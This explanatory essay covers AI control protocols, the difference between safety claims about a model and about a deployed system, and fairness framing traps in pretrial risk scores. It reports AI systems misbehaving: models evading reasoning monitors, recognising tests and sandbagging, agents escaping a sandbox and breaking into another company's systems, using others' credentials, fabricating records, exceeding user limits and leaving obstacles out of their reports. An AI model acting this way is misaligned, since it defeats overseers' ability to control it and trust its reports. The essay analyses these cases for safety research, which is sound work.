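# AI control protocols and the claim that a deployed system, not a model, is safe

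## What does it mean to claim that a system, rather than a model, is safe?

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies how an organisation can use an AI model without first establishing that the model is trustworthy. In the older field of alignment, researchers try to produce models that pursue the goals their developers intend. Control researchers start from the possibility that alignment has failed, or that nobody can tell whether it has succeeded, and ask whether the model's surroundings would still keep the harm within bounds. These surroundings include the model's tools and permissions, the monitors that check its output, the procedures for handling what they flag, and the people who run and oversee it all. Together with the model, they form the *deployed system*.

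A safe model does not guarantee a safe deployed system. A well-behaved model can still do damage if it is deployed badly. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) traces failures to data, surrounding software and workflow, and concludes that evidence about the model cannot by itself show that the deployed system is robust. Control researchers work on the assumption that a well-designed deployment might keep even a treacherous model from doing much damage.

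### The parts of a safety claim

A *safety claim* is a statement that something will not cause more than an accepted level of harm in a stated use. It must specify the subject, the harm, the setting and the tolerated level of risk. "This AI is safe" leaves out the last three and may not identify the subject clearly.

Engineers in other industries accept that some risk must be tolerated. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and what is tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values. The guide warns that the public tends to understand "safe" as "protected from all hazards", and it recommends replacing the word, wherever possible, with a description of what the thing is for, so that a "safety helmet" becomes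 a "protective helmet".

A safety claim also depends on the setting. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, imagine the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the controls include a limit on its force. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Evidence that the robot is safe in one setting would therefore do little to establish whether it is safe in the other.

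Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch how a claim might set a specific limit for a model open to anyone with a free account. The risk is unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million per year. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, work out a more detailed claim for RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that share a workspace with people, which wants an AI agent to write product code. The claim is that the agent, including any updates over the next three months, has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm in that time. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products it helped to write. All of these figures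 are open to dispute (Barrett and colleagues themselves note that nobody derived the 1 in 10,000), but they make the claims specific enough to challenge.

Published claims are often vaguer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that many don't make clear what counts as acceptably safe, for instance because they call a system "no worse than" a baseline whose own safety nobody has established. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers could not tell whether the "AI model" in a published safety case was the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails. They also found no definition of "severe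 harm" and could not tell whether "internal deployment" covered only Google DeepMind or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

### Two claims about one coding agent

Suppose a company gives its engineers a coding agent: an AI model that reads the company's code, writes changes and submits them for inclusion in the product. A manager worries that the agent might sabotage the work, say by planting a flaw that looks like an ordinary slip. Her staff could offer her either of two assurances:

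- This model would not sabotage our code.
- We would catch sabotage by this model before it did serious damage.

"This model would not" is a claim about the model's *disposition*, meaning what it tends to do and would do in situations nobody has tested yet. "We would catch" is a claim about the deployed system, where "we" includes monitoring software and written rules as well as employees. Lee and colleagues draw much the same distinction between intrinsic claims, which depend on properties inside the model, and control-based claims, which depend on limits outside it. The two are easy to confuse because a user might see no difference between them. When a dangerous request is refused, the claim is intrinsic if the model declined because its training taught it to, and control-based if a filter around the model blocked the request.

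*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's general approach, describes two successive lines of defence. Training should produce an aligned model. Measures such as monitoring and access control should then limit the harm "even if the model is misaligned". For these measures, Shah and colleagues treat the AI as an untrusted insider, like an employee who has a valid pass but may be working for someone else.

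A *control protocol* is a set of rules for keeping a deployment safe as a whole when the model in it might work against its operators. An *untrusted model*, which the protocol's designers assume may be hostile, does the work. One or more *trusted monitors*, which they assume are not hostile, check that work. These monitors are often weaker models. Human reviewers examine some of the work closely, up to an *audit budget*, the amount of close review the organisation is willing to pay for. Because "trusted" and "untrusted" are assumptions, a model can be called untrusted even if nobody has seen it do anything wrong. A trusted monitor can also miss things, even if it is not hostile.

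### What would support or refute each claim

To believe that the agent would not sabotage the code, the manager needs to know how it would behave when it had a real chance to do so. Tests help, but only for situations that resemble them, and a model that can tell a test from real work might behave well only when it is being tested. One clear case of deliberate sabotage refutes the claim, even if a reviewer spots it within the hour and nothing breaks.

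The same event gives some support to the claim that the company would catch sabotage, since the agent tried and the company caught it. Repeated attempts should still alarm the manager, because the company could miss any one of them. Sabotage that gets through and does serious damage would refute the claim. An exercise could refute it long before that, if testers plant harmful changes and the checkers miss more of them than the claim allows. Exercises matter because nobody records the sabotage that checks miss. A company could go a year without a known incident because its checks caught everything before it did harm, because the agent never tried, or because the checks missed something whose damage had yet to show. For RobotCorp, Barrett and colleagues mark the evidence for the new controls as still to be gathered, and their draft supports only a decision to fund further work.

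Safeguards must be more reliable if a company cannot rely on the model's disposition. The chance of serious damage from sabotage is the chance that the agent attempts it multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. RobotCorp's allowance for harm from scheming, where the agent covertly pursues its own aims, is 1 in 40,000 over the three months. If the company could show that the chance of any attempt was at most 1 in 100, its safeguards could fail 1 time in 400 and still meet the target. If it assumes that the agent will certainly try, they may fail only 1 time in 40,000. To demonstrate that rate by exercises alone, at 95% confidence, testers would need about 120,000 independent trials without a miss. Besides checking code, the RobotCorp draft relies on physical limits built into the robots to stop harm if bad code reaches them.

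There is also an old engineering objection to relying on safeguards at all. ISO/IEC rank inherently safe design above guards and protective devices because experience has shown that even well-designed guards can fail and that people bypass them. By that ranking, a trustworthy model is better than a closely watched one, and Shah and colleagues, who put alignment first, seem to agree. But it is hard to show that a model is trustworthy. Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that uses a model's alignment to establish that it would be harmless wherever a customer used it.

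### What the system claim still assumes about the model

To claim that a system is safe, a company still needs to know what the model is able to do, because the claim depends heavily on the model's abilities, though no longer on its inclinations. A monitor that reliably catches clumsy sabotage may miss sabotage by a model far more skilled than itself. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as that gap widens, especially at machine scale and speed.

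The RobotCorp draft sets its target for catching harmful code against an opponent that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer. The target also applies to a particular model version with particular surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the company has to validate the arrangement again before restoring the agent's full rights.

But then somebody has to show that the real agent is no stronger than the imagined opponent, and that is a fact about the model. Tests of ability may miss this, since a model that recognises a test can underperform on purpose. Barrett and colleagues treat this as a serious problem for arguments that a model is *unable* to do harm, but think it doesn't apply to arguments from control. That seems a little generous, because a company that designs its safeguards for an opponent of a certain strength is relying on the model being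 no stronger.

Similarity between the agent and its monitor matters as well as strength. McDermid and colleagues point out that two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. A monitor that shares the agent's training may therefore share its blind spots, and both could fail in the same way at the same time, which safety engineers call a common mode failure. So the claim that the company would catch sabotage holds only for agents up to a certain ability, watched by checkers that do not share their blind spots.

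### Where the line falls

Every such claim also depends on a *system boundary*, the line between what a safety analysis includes and what it takes as given or ignores. Barrett and colleagues draw the boundary for RobotCorp around the agent with its software and permissions, the monitoring of its code, the company's IT security controls and the protective features of the robots. They exclude the base model as Google supplies it, the internet, RobotCorp's corporate functions, law and regulation, and the person who decides whether to deploy.

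Moving the system boundary can change the verdict. Barrett and colleagues could not make a case for the agent as they had first framed the deployment. The case became feasible once they had expanded the system to include the software development process, the way the organisation learns and the robots' wider surroundings, and had specified new controls there. They also lowered the stakes, from a decision to deploy to a decision to keep investing. The wider boundary brought in real safeguards that the narrower one had left out, though a sceptic might call the change gerrymandering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds only limited guidance on drawing boundaries for composite or vendor-integrated systems, which include a coding agent that a company buys in.

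The boundary also limits who can rely on the claim. Google DeepMind's safety case assumed the oversight inside the company, but "a customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment", as Barrett and colleagues put it.

A *threat model*, a statement of which actors and harms a safety measure should guard against, narrows the safety claim further. Both of the manager's assurances cover deliberate sabotage by the model, but not an accidental bug that does the same damage or an employee who tells the agent to do harm. Shah and colleagues sort the risks of advanced AI into misuse by people, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks, which are harms that arise among many people, organisations and AI systems without any one of them being at fault. They set the last two aside because, they argue, standard safety engineering can greatly reduce mistakes, and structural risks often need new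 norms or institutions. The RobotCorp draft does count human malice and honest mistakes towards its 1 in 10,000, but leaves the arguments about them to separate safety cases.

Safety scientists would say that moving from model to system is a step in the right direction. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that they regard safety as an emergent property of the composed system that is hard to express in terms of its parts, whereas a model's score on a safety benchmark describes a part. But they don't identify a natural point at which to stop widening the system. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes a scheme in which a system, together with everything that assures it, can become a component of a larger system that also needs assurance.

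When a safety claim covers a deployed system instead of a model, the analysis takes in more of the people involved, since a control protocol includes human reviewers, but it still leaves out some of the institution around them. Fairness researchers distinguish an algorithmic frame, which stops at a model's inputs and outputs, from a sociotechnical one, which also includes the surrounding people and institutions. RobotCorp's system includes its reviewers as checkers of code, but not the corporate functions, which presumably decide how many reviewers there are and how much time each has. Barrett and colleagues also leave open the doubt that continued use of the agent may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. They rate this doubt as serious and think neither more evidence nor better argument could resolve it.

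## Why have developers begun to rest safety claims on the system?

A company that claims its deployed system is safe needs more evidence than one that vouches only for a model, because it must account for monitors, permissions and staff as well as measure what the model can do. Developers have begun to make such claims anyway, partly because a model often cannot detect whether its user means harm, and partly because tests cannot establish how a model will behave once it is in use. Another argument for the change is that safety engineers in other industries have always judged a product in the setting where people use it. These arguments support somewhat different claims about the system, and none makes the model's disposition irrelevant.

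### Context that the model cannot see

In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends on context. A phishing email, for example, lures its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, but its text may be just a reminder about an urgent deadline. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. To make a model refuse every phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any email, which would also prevent marketing departments from using it.

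Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model guaranteed never to help one would have to refuse anyone doing bioengineering. A model that never stated a falsehood could still help a disinformation campaign by accurately summarising real news stories, to which the campaigners would add misleading context. In all these cases the adversary keeps the relevant facts from the model. Better training cannot supply those facts, so the model will still help some people it should refuse and refuse others it should help.

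Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. The first version of their essay also listed intimate images made without consent, but they withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person pictured agreed. Many developers block all intimate imagery anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the trade is worthwhile, because refusing all such images sacrifices much less than refusing all emails would. So a rule inside the model can work even when the model lacks context, provided that people can do without the harmless uses it also blocks.

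In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024) agreed with many of these points but objected to the blanket conclusion. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting around it, and that choosing well takes skill. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that aligning models is not useless. They also seem to mean different things by a "model property". For O'Keefe, safety is a model property when changing the model is a sensible way to reduce harm. When Narayanan and Kapoor say it is not one, they mean that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without a specified context. Both can be right. Better brakes make a car safer, for example, but nobody can say whether a brake is safe without knowing what vehicle it will go into.

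The essay is mainly about misuse by people, which is a more serious limit, at least for AI control. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies to many other failures "though less strongly". When a coding agent sabotages its employer's product, the checkers are the ones missing information, because the agent knows what it has planted and they have to find it. Giving such a model more context would not make it safer, and might make it more dangerous. The case for assuming that a model may be hostile therefore needs other support.

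Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend defences far outside a developer's own deployment. Against phishing, they recommend email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses, which mostly belong to other organisations. A developer can do part of the job by monitoring how customers use its model, since an analyst reviewing hundreds of requests from one account has far more evidence than a model judging one request at a time. OpenAI similarly argued in July 2026 that safety checks on long-running agents should consider what a sequence of actions is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed. But a developer cannot count another organisation's spam filter towards its safety claim without evidence that the filter works. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that defences of this kind place a great burden on the rest of society.

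They suspect that people keep treating safety as a model property because it would be convenient if it were one. A company could test its model, release it and accept liability only if its safety guarantee failed. When safety depends on several parties, it is much harder to say who is responsible.

### Dispositions that tests cannot settle

Control researchers assume the worst about a model because developers have trouble ruling it out. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) that it cannot put a model in every environment it might meet, so it relies on tests and observations in narrower settings. These can mislead if the model recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the evaluator wants. More capable models are better at detecting artificial situations, so the next generation may recognise a test that the previous one did not.

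In a recent study, OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the evaluation itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising, because one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. OpenAI thinks that a model's beliefs about what a test is for may help explain the gap. Even so, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

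So a company may learn from its tests that a new model is worse than the last one without learning how often either will misbehave. That is enough for some decisions, but not for a claim like the one in the RobotCorp example, where the company could relax its safeguards only if it could estimate the probability that the agent would attempt sabotage.

Observing the model in real use avoids some of this artificiality, but rare failures may take a long time to appear, and monitors may miss them when they do. Safeguards that block an action also limit what OpenAI can learn about how the model would have behaved without them. A company that relies heavily on its safeguards will therefore have less evidence about whether it could safely rely on anything else.

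OpenAI also uses AI auditors to search for conditions under which a model misbehaves. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and making up replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can refute the claim that a model is well disposed, but finding no failures does much less to prove it. OpenAI also checks whether its safeguards would catch the failures the auditors provoke, and plans to make such auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

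A model's dispositions are hard to test, which favours the system claim, since a company that assumes its model is hostile need not find out whether it is. But the system's safety still depends partly on the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains that monitoring depends on the model's "monitorability", meaning how reliably a monitor can spot bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out.

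How well a model can be monitored depends partly on the model itself, and it can get worse from one release to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, evades monitors of its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in some tests. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to have little value soon where it matters most, though he grants that monitors with access to actions as well as reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage for now. If he is right, a company cannot trust its monitors without first learning a good deal about the model being monitored.

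### Upstream and downstream

Engineers have long looked beyond the component and assessed a product in its context of use, as with McDermid and colleagues' robot in the care home and the factory. McDermid and colleagues call this traditional practice *downstream* safety. They use *upstream* safety for the newer work on general-purpose AI, in which developers assess a model's capabilities and add controls before anyone has decided what the model will be used for.

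A downstream analysis begins with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump set to the wrong dosage rate. Engineers trace the human and technical failures that could cause it, down to a sticking valve, and design the product so that no single failure can cause it. An upstream analysis begins with a capability, such as the ability to automate cyber-attacks. McDermid and colleagues object that a capability isn't a hazard. A model that can acquire computing resources might use them to do great harm, to search for signs of cancer or to produce pictures of cats. On the downstream view, people can assess a model's risks and benefits only in a particular application.

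Engineers sometimes analyse a part without knowing where it will go. A safety standard for cars calls this a "safety element out of context". One of the three authors advised on one such part, a flat motor for electric vehicles. A manufacturer might fit one to each wheel, one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Covering every arrangement proved more complex than analysing an actual design. A general-purpose model, which customers can adapt and connect to almost anything, looks like a much harder case of the same problem.

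This precedent shows that a safety analysis needs a context, but not that an AI developer can supply one. Downstream methods were developed for products whose design the analysts could inspect, and for a single decision to deploy, with less scrutiny of later updates. AI developers change their models much faster, and users then change them further. A developer also knows much more about the setting when its own staff run the model on its own computers than when millions of strangers use it. The engineering argument for a system claim is therefore strongest for models used inside the company. Engineers also never stopped caring about components, since building critical parts to a high standard is one of the downstream controls.

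### How far practice has moved

McDermid and colleagues also describe a proposal to build safety cases from a few basic arguments. An *inability* argument is that the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. A *control* argument is that existing measures would prevent such an outcome, and a *trustworthiness* argument is that the model could cause one but would not. Under the proposal, developers would change the mix of arguments as models become more powerful.

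Inability is the easiest of these to lose. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability must have adequate safeguards before the company deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, regardless of deployment plans. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced a revision of these rules, predicted that safety would "increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards in place". By November 2026 OpenAI was releasing a model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so it could no longer argue that the model was too weak to cause serious harm in that area.

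Google DeepMind planned for a similar progression. Its 2024 framework, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, began with fine-tuning the model for safety and filtering its output. At higher levels of risk it called for a wider set of safeguards, and then for a safety case showing that incidents would stay below a set limit. McDermid and colleagues found the limit puzzling, because with harms so severe any number above zero seems too many. They suggest it could make sense if an incident is counted whenever a safeguard has to act, so that several more would have to fail before anyone came to harm. On that reading, the limit is a claim about the system. But Google DeepMind has not relied on control alone. Its published safety case on scheming argued from inability, and the general approach Shah and colleagues set out in 2025 put training an aligned model first.

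According to Mowshowitz, a risk report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how the company had to rewind the training of its Mythos model after a bad alignment mistake. Anthropic evidently thought the flaw worth removing from the model, whatever safeguards it had around it, though the episode does not show how much weight the company puts on alignment when it judges the remaining risk. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, likewise covers both measures that change the model, by limiting its capabilities or aligning its behaviour, and measures that detect misuse and restrict access.

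OpenAI has given the most detail on how the mix changes. In August 2026, after its agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, it named monitoring, alignment and security as safeguards that reinforce one another. It also told staff to pause the work if they could not clear a serious alarm within 30 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It described full safety cases as an aspiration.

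These guidelines cover training rather than deployment, which reflects a change in when developers expect problems. The British government's AI Security Institute observes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building the model. At that stage, the "deployed system" is the developer's own research cluster.

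The statement of 18 November divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, and trains its frontier models without live internet access, because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Once employees start to use a model for practical work, it can reach more of the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. At this stage, OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). Alignment and system-level controls become still more important as the model becomes available to the public. At each stage, the company asks whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access.

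OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour as more people gain access to it, because the company loosens the model's restrictions. A sandbox suits a model that doesn't need to reach anything, but customers want an agent that can work on their own files with their own tools. By the time OpenAI loosens the restrictions, it should also have more evidence about the model's behaviour, from tests and from its employees' use.

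OpenAI relies on containment early in a model's development because it has even less reason to trust a half-trained model than a finished one. Containment has not proved dependable, however, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxes alone. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet despite the company's network restrictions. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

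### The model OpenAI did not release

Eight days after that containment failure, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled a launch because of a model's disposition. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026), the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users had set. It would continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe, and it was less reliable than its predecessor in telling users what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026).

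If OpenAI had rested its claim wholly on the system, it could have released the model with tighter permissions and closer monitoring. Instead, it chose to investigate the cause and train the same base model further. This may have been an ordinary product decision, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as part of the "normal course" of business. An agent that misreports its work is a bad product whether or not it is dangerous. But an outside customer will find it hard to tell a flaw in the product from a danger, because the customer may check the work only by reading the agent's own report.

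GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI said it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Alignment results can evidently stop a release, but a model need not improve on every measure to be released. It is also unclear whether steady scores mean steady behaviour. Mowshowitz thinks they suggest that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

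Some of the alignment tests check whether the model will cooperate with the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two other models, includes headings on obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and respecting automatic review. A pure control argument would not depend on this cooperation.

OpenAI has asked an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, to assess a similar mix of claims. Mowshowitz lists four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Three concern the model: that training gave it no incentive to subvert its developers, that strong tests do not provoke it into trying, and that it has not tried during internal use. The fourth is that the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable. The third claim depends on the fourth, because if the monitors could have missed an attempt, finding none is weak evidence that the model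 never tried.

OpenAI uses capability findings to decide how much protection a model needs. During training, the company relies mostly on containment and monitoring. Once employees use the model, it relies on both alignment and monitoring, and by public release it depends heavily on alignment and the controls built into the product. It therefore relies most on the model's disposition in the settings it knows least about, where Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest and tests are least likely to resemble what the model will encounter.

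## What makes a frame algorithmic, and what makes it sociotechnical?

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning have argued over how much of a model's surroundings an analysis should include. Computer scientists learn early to treat a component as a black box and describe it only by its inputs and outputs. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) traces overly narrow analyses to this habit. Most papers on fair machine learning treated fairness as a property of such a box. Selbst and colleagues call this a category error, because fairness is a property of social systems, such as employment or criminal justice, not of the tools inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor later made a similar argument about safety.

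### One risk score in three frames

The main example is a pretrial risk score. Soon after an arrest, an American judge must decide whether to release the defendant without payment, set bail or keep the defendant in jail. In many courts the judge first sees this score, which estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or, in some versions, commit another crime.

In the *algorithmic frame*, an analyst looks only at the model and judges it by how its outputs relate to its inputs. She checks how often the score correctly predicts missed court dates, both in the records used to build it and in similar new ones, and takes those records as given. Selbst and colleagues argue that nobody can even define fairness in this frame, since the only aim is to match the labels in the data.

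The *data frame* also includes the data in the analysis. The analyst can ask whether an arrest is a good sign that someone committed a crime, and whether the score errs more often for one racial group than for another. Her work might end in a formal guarantee, which Selbst and colleagues imagine along these lines: if a court uses the tool's thresholds for low, medium and high risk, its treatment of racial groups will differ by no more than a stated percentage.

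The *sociotechnical frame* adds the people and institutions that act on the score. A judge, who is usually free to ignore the score, decides whether the defendant goes home, pays bail or stays in jail.

An invented example shows how much the judge can change the outcome. Suppose the guarantee allows a gap of five percentage points between two groups, and the tool recommends bail only for people it rates as high risk. Of every 100 defendants, it rates 30 as high risk and 20 as medium in the first group, and 32 as high risk and 30 as medium in the second. A judge who always follows the tool demands bail from 30 people in the first group and 32 in the second, well within the guarantee. A more cautious judge demands bail for medium risk too, so the numbers rise to 50 and 62, a gap of 12 points, even though she applies the same rule to everybody. Another judge follows every recommendation to set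 bail, but overrules the recommendation to release in one case in ten for the first group and one in five for the second. He demands bail from 37 and about 46 people, a gap of about nine points.

All three judges used the same tool. Leaving them out of the analysis is an example of what Selbst and colleagues call the *framing trap*, the failure to model the whole system over which a social goal such as fairness must hold. Without a model of the judge, the analyst cannot guarantee anything about the court's decisions. She can't even tell whether the judge will widen or narrow the gap between the groups, since a judge who randomly overruled release recommendations, equally often in both groups, would narrow it slightly.

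### What judges did with the advice

Selbst and colleagues focused on what a guarantee requires and cited only a few studies of how judges behave. Field trials have since supplied more evidence. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in four Utah counties that randomised whether judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score calculated from a defendant's age and criminal history. The data cover 9,855 first arrests. When judges saw the score, it recommended release without cash bail in about 64% of cases, and they followed that recommendation only 28% of the time. When they did not see it, they released about 20% of the people it would have recommended for release. The advice seems to have had some effect, but a guarantee based only on the recommendations would have described a far more lenient court than the one defendants faced.

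An earlier trial of the same tool in another jurisdiction found the opposite pattern. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that the tool tended to be harsher when it and the judge disagreed. The scores use the same formula everywhere, so an analyst looking only at them could not have predicted this contrast. It may come from the judges, from each jurisdiction's own rules for turning scores into recommendations, or from both.

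Judges may also agree with a tool without being influenced by it. In the first randomised trial in real courts, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, yet their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no recommendation. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of this research, therefore separates a tool's accuracy from its effect on decisions, and concludes that the effects so far have been modest at most. It found little sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores. But in a study of sentencing in Virginia that it discusses, judges' departures from the advice tended to mean longer sentences for Black defendants. Selbst and colleagues warned that this kind of bias could make a guarantee completely invalid.

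Including the judge in the frame does not help much if the analyst is wrong about how judges behave. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a tool for predicting reoffending, objects that many researchers assume, without evidence, that officials rely on such tools uncritically. A model built on that assumption would have badly mispredicted how these judges responded to the tool.

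### Four more traps

Selbst and colleagues describe four other traps, and an analyst who has accounted for the judge can still fall into any of them. The *portability trap* is to assume that a tool designed for one setting will do the same job in another. French engineers designed light bulbs and generators for West Africa without considering how villages there might share a generator or pay for electricity, and the equipment failed.

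The *solutionism trap* is to overlook the possibility that the best answer involves no new technology. An analyst who starts from a risk score and works outwards may never compare it with a policy of releasing by default anyone charged with a non-violent crime. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies the traps to AI safety and recommends that researchers address this one first, by asking whether a technical solution is worth designing.

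The *formalism trap* is assuming that a mathematical definition captures everything people mean by a word like "fair". The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score. ProPublica journalists showed that its error rates differed between groups, and its makers replied that it was fair because its predictions were equally accurate for each group. Both standards sound reasonable, but a tool generally cannot meet both when the groups reoffend at different rates.

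Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people and is wrong about 20 of them, or 40% of the 50 who will not reoffend. In the second it flags 20 people and is wrong about eight of them, or 10% of the 80 who will not reoffend. A flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either group, but someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

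Mathematics can show that the two standards conflict, but not which one to prefer. Selbst and colleagues add that there may be no adequate formula, because fairness can depend on procedure as well as outcome. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal. A measure based only on who lost their job cannot distinguish the two cases.

The *ripple-effect trap* is to overlook how a new tool changes the people and institutions around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company made it, and their response may change as they get used to it. The people being scored adapt as well. COMPAS relied partly on a questionnaire that included a question about how many of the defendant's friends had been arrested, and a defendant who realizes that the answer could raise their score has a reason to lie.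 A tool can also shift an institution's priorities. Courts sentence people for many reasons, including deterrence and rehabilitation, but a risk score measures only how dangerous someone seems, and judges may give dangerousness more weight because it is the only consideration with a score.

People can use new technology to continue an old dispute. Radiologists and technicians at two otherwise identical hospitals were already competing for authority. When the hospitals acquired CT scanners, the two groups argued over who could run them and interpret the results.

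### How an omission spreads

Analysts can fall into these traps before anyone has built anything. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan et al., 2025) studies the documents in which UWV, the Dutch public employment agency, invited bids for a system that would recommend vacancies to jobseekers based on their skills. The paper defines a *misabstraction* as a simplified description that omits something critical about its setting and so causes problems when the resulting design is used there.

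They use four frames. Their algorithmic frame includes data and fairness measures, so it covers roughly the same ground as Selbst and colleagues' algorithmic and data frames combined. The other three split up the sociotechnical frame. They found something missing in each.

| Frame | What it contains | What the documents left out |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The model, its data and its performance measures | Any minimum quality for recommendations, or any comparison of results across groups |
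| Operational | Caseworkers using the system | Whether caseworkers could see the reasons for a match |
| Organisational | Management, contracts and complaints | A way for jobseekers to complain about the system |
| Institutional | Laws and social norms | Any reference to the law against discrimination |

These omissions can make one another worse. Suppose the system recommends fewer suitable jobs to older people. Because the documents mention data-protection law but not discrimination law, the supplier has no contractual reason to test for this, and the flaw is still there at launch. Caseworkers who cannot see why the system made a match will struggle to notice the pattern, so they report little, and the developers may then assume the system is working well. Jobseekers who have no way to complain about the system complain to their caseworkers, who may not be able to fix it. By this point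 people have missed job opportunities because of a gap in the legal requirements, and correcting the model would remove only part of the cause.

Nobody had yet built the system, so de Troya and colleagues could not observe any harm, and the chain shows only how harm might arise. They also concede that UWV may already have had a complaints procedure that the documents did not mention. That possibility weakens the evidence about the agency more than the evidence about the design, since a supplier works from the requirements in the documents.

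### Where should an analysis stop?

Every analysis must draw a boundary, so the framing trap seems unavoidable. A mobile phone depends on chargers, satellites, network companies, regulators and standards committees, and no phone designer could model them all. If every omission counts as a mistake, critics can fault any analysis without showing how to improve it.

Selbst and colleagues accept that including everything would be impossible and would destroy the benefits of abstraction. On their account, the boundary should contain the people and institutions on which the goal depends. An analyst should first identify the decision the goal applies to, which in the pretrial example is whether to release or detain, and then include whoever affects whether that decision is fair. By this standard, it is a serious mistake to leave out the judge but not the company that cleans the courthouse. The analyst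 should also say which parts of the system she examined, so that others know how far the guarantee extends. The RobotCorp draft does this fairly well, since it lists what it excludes.

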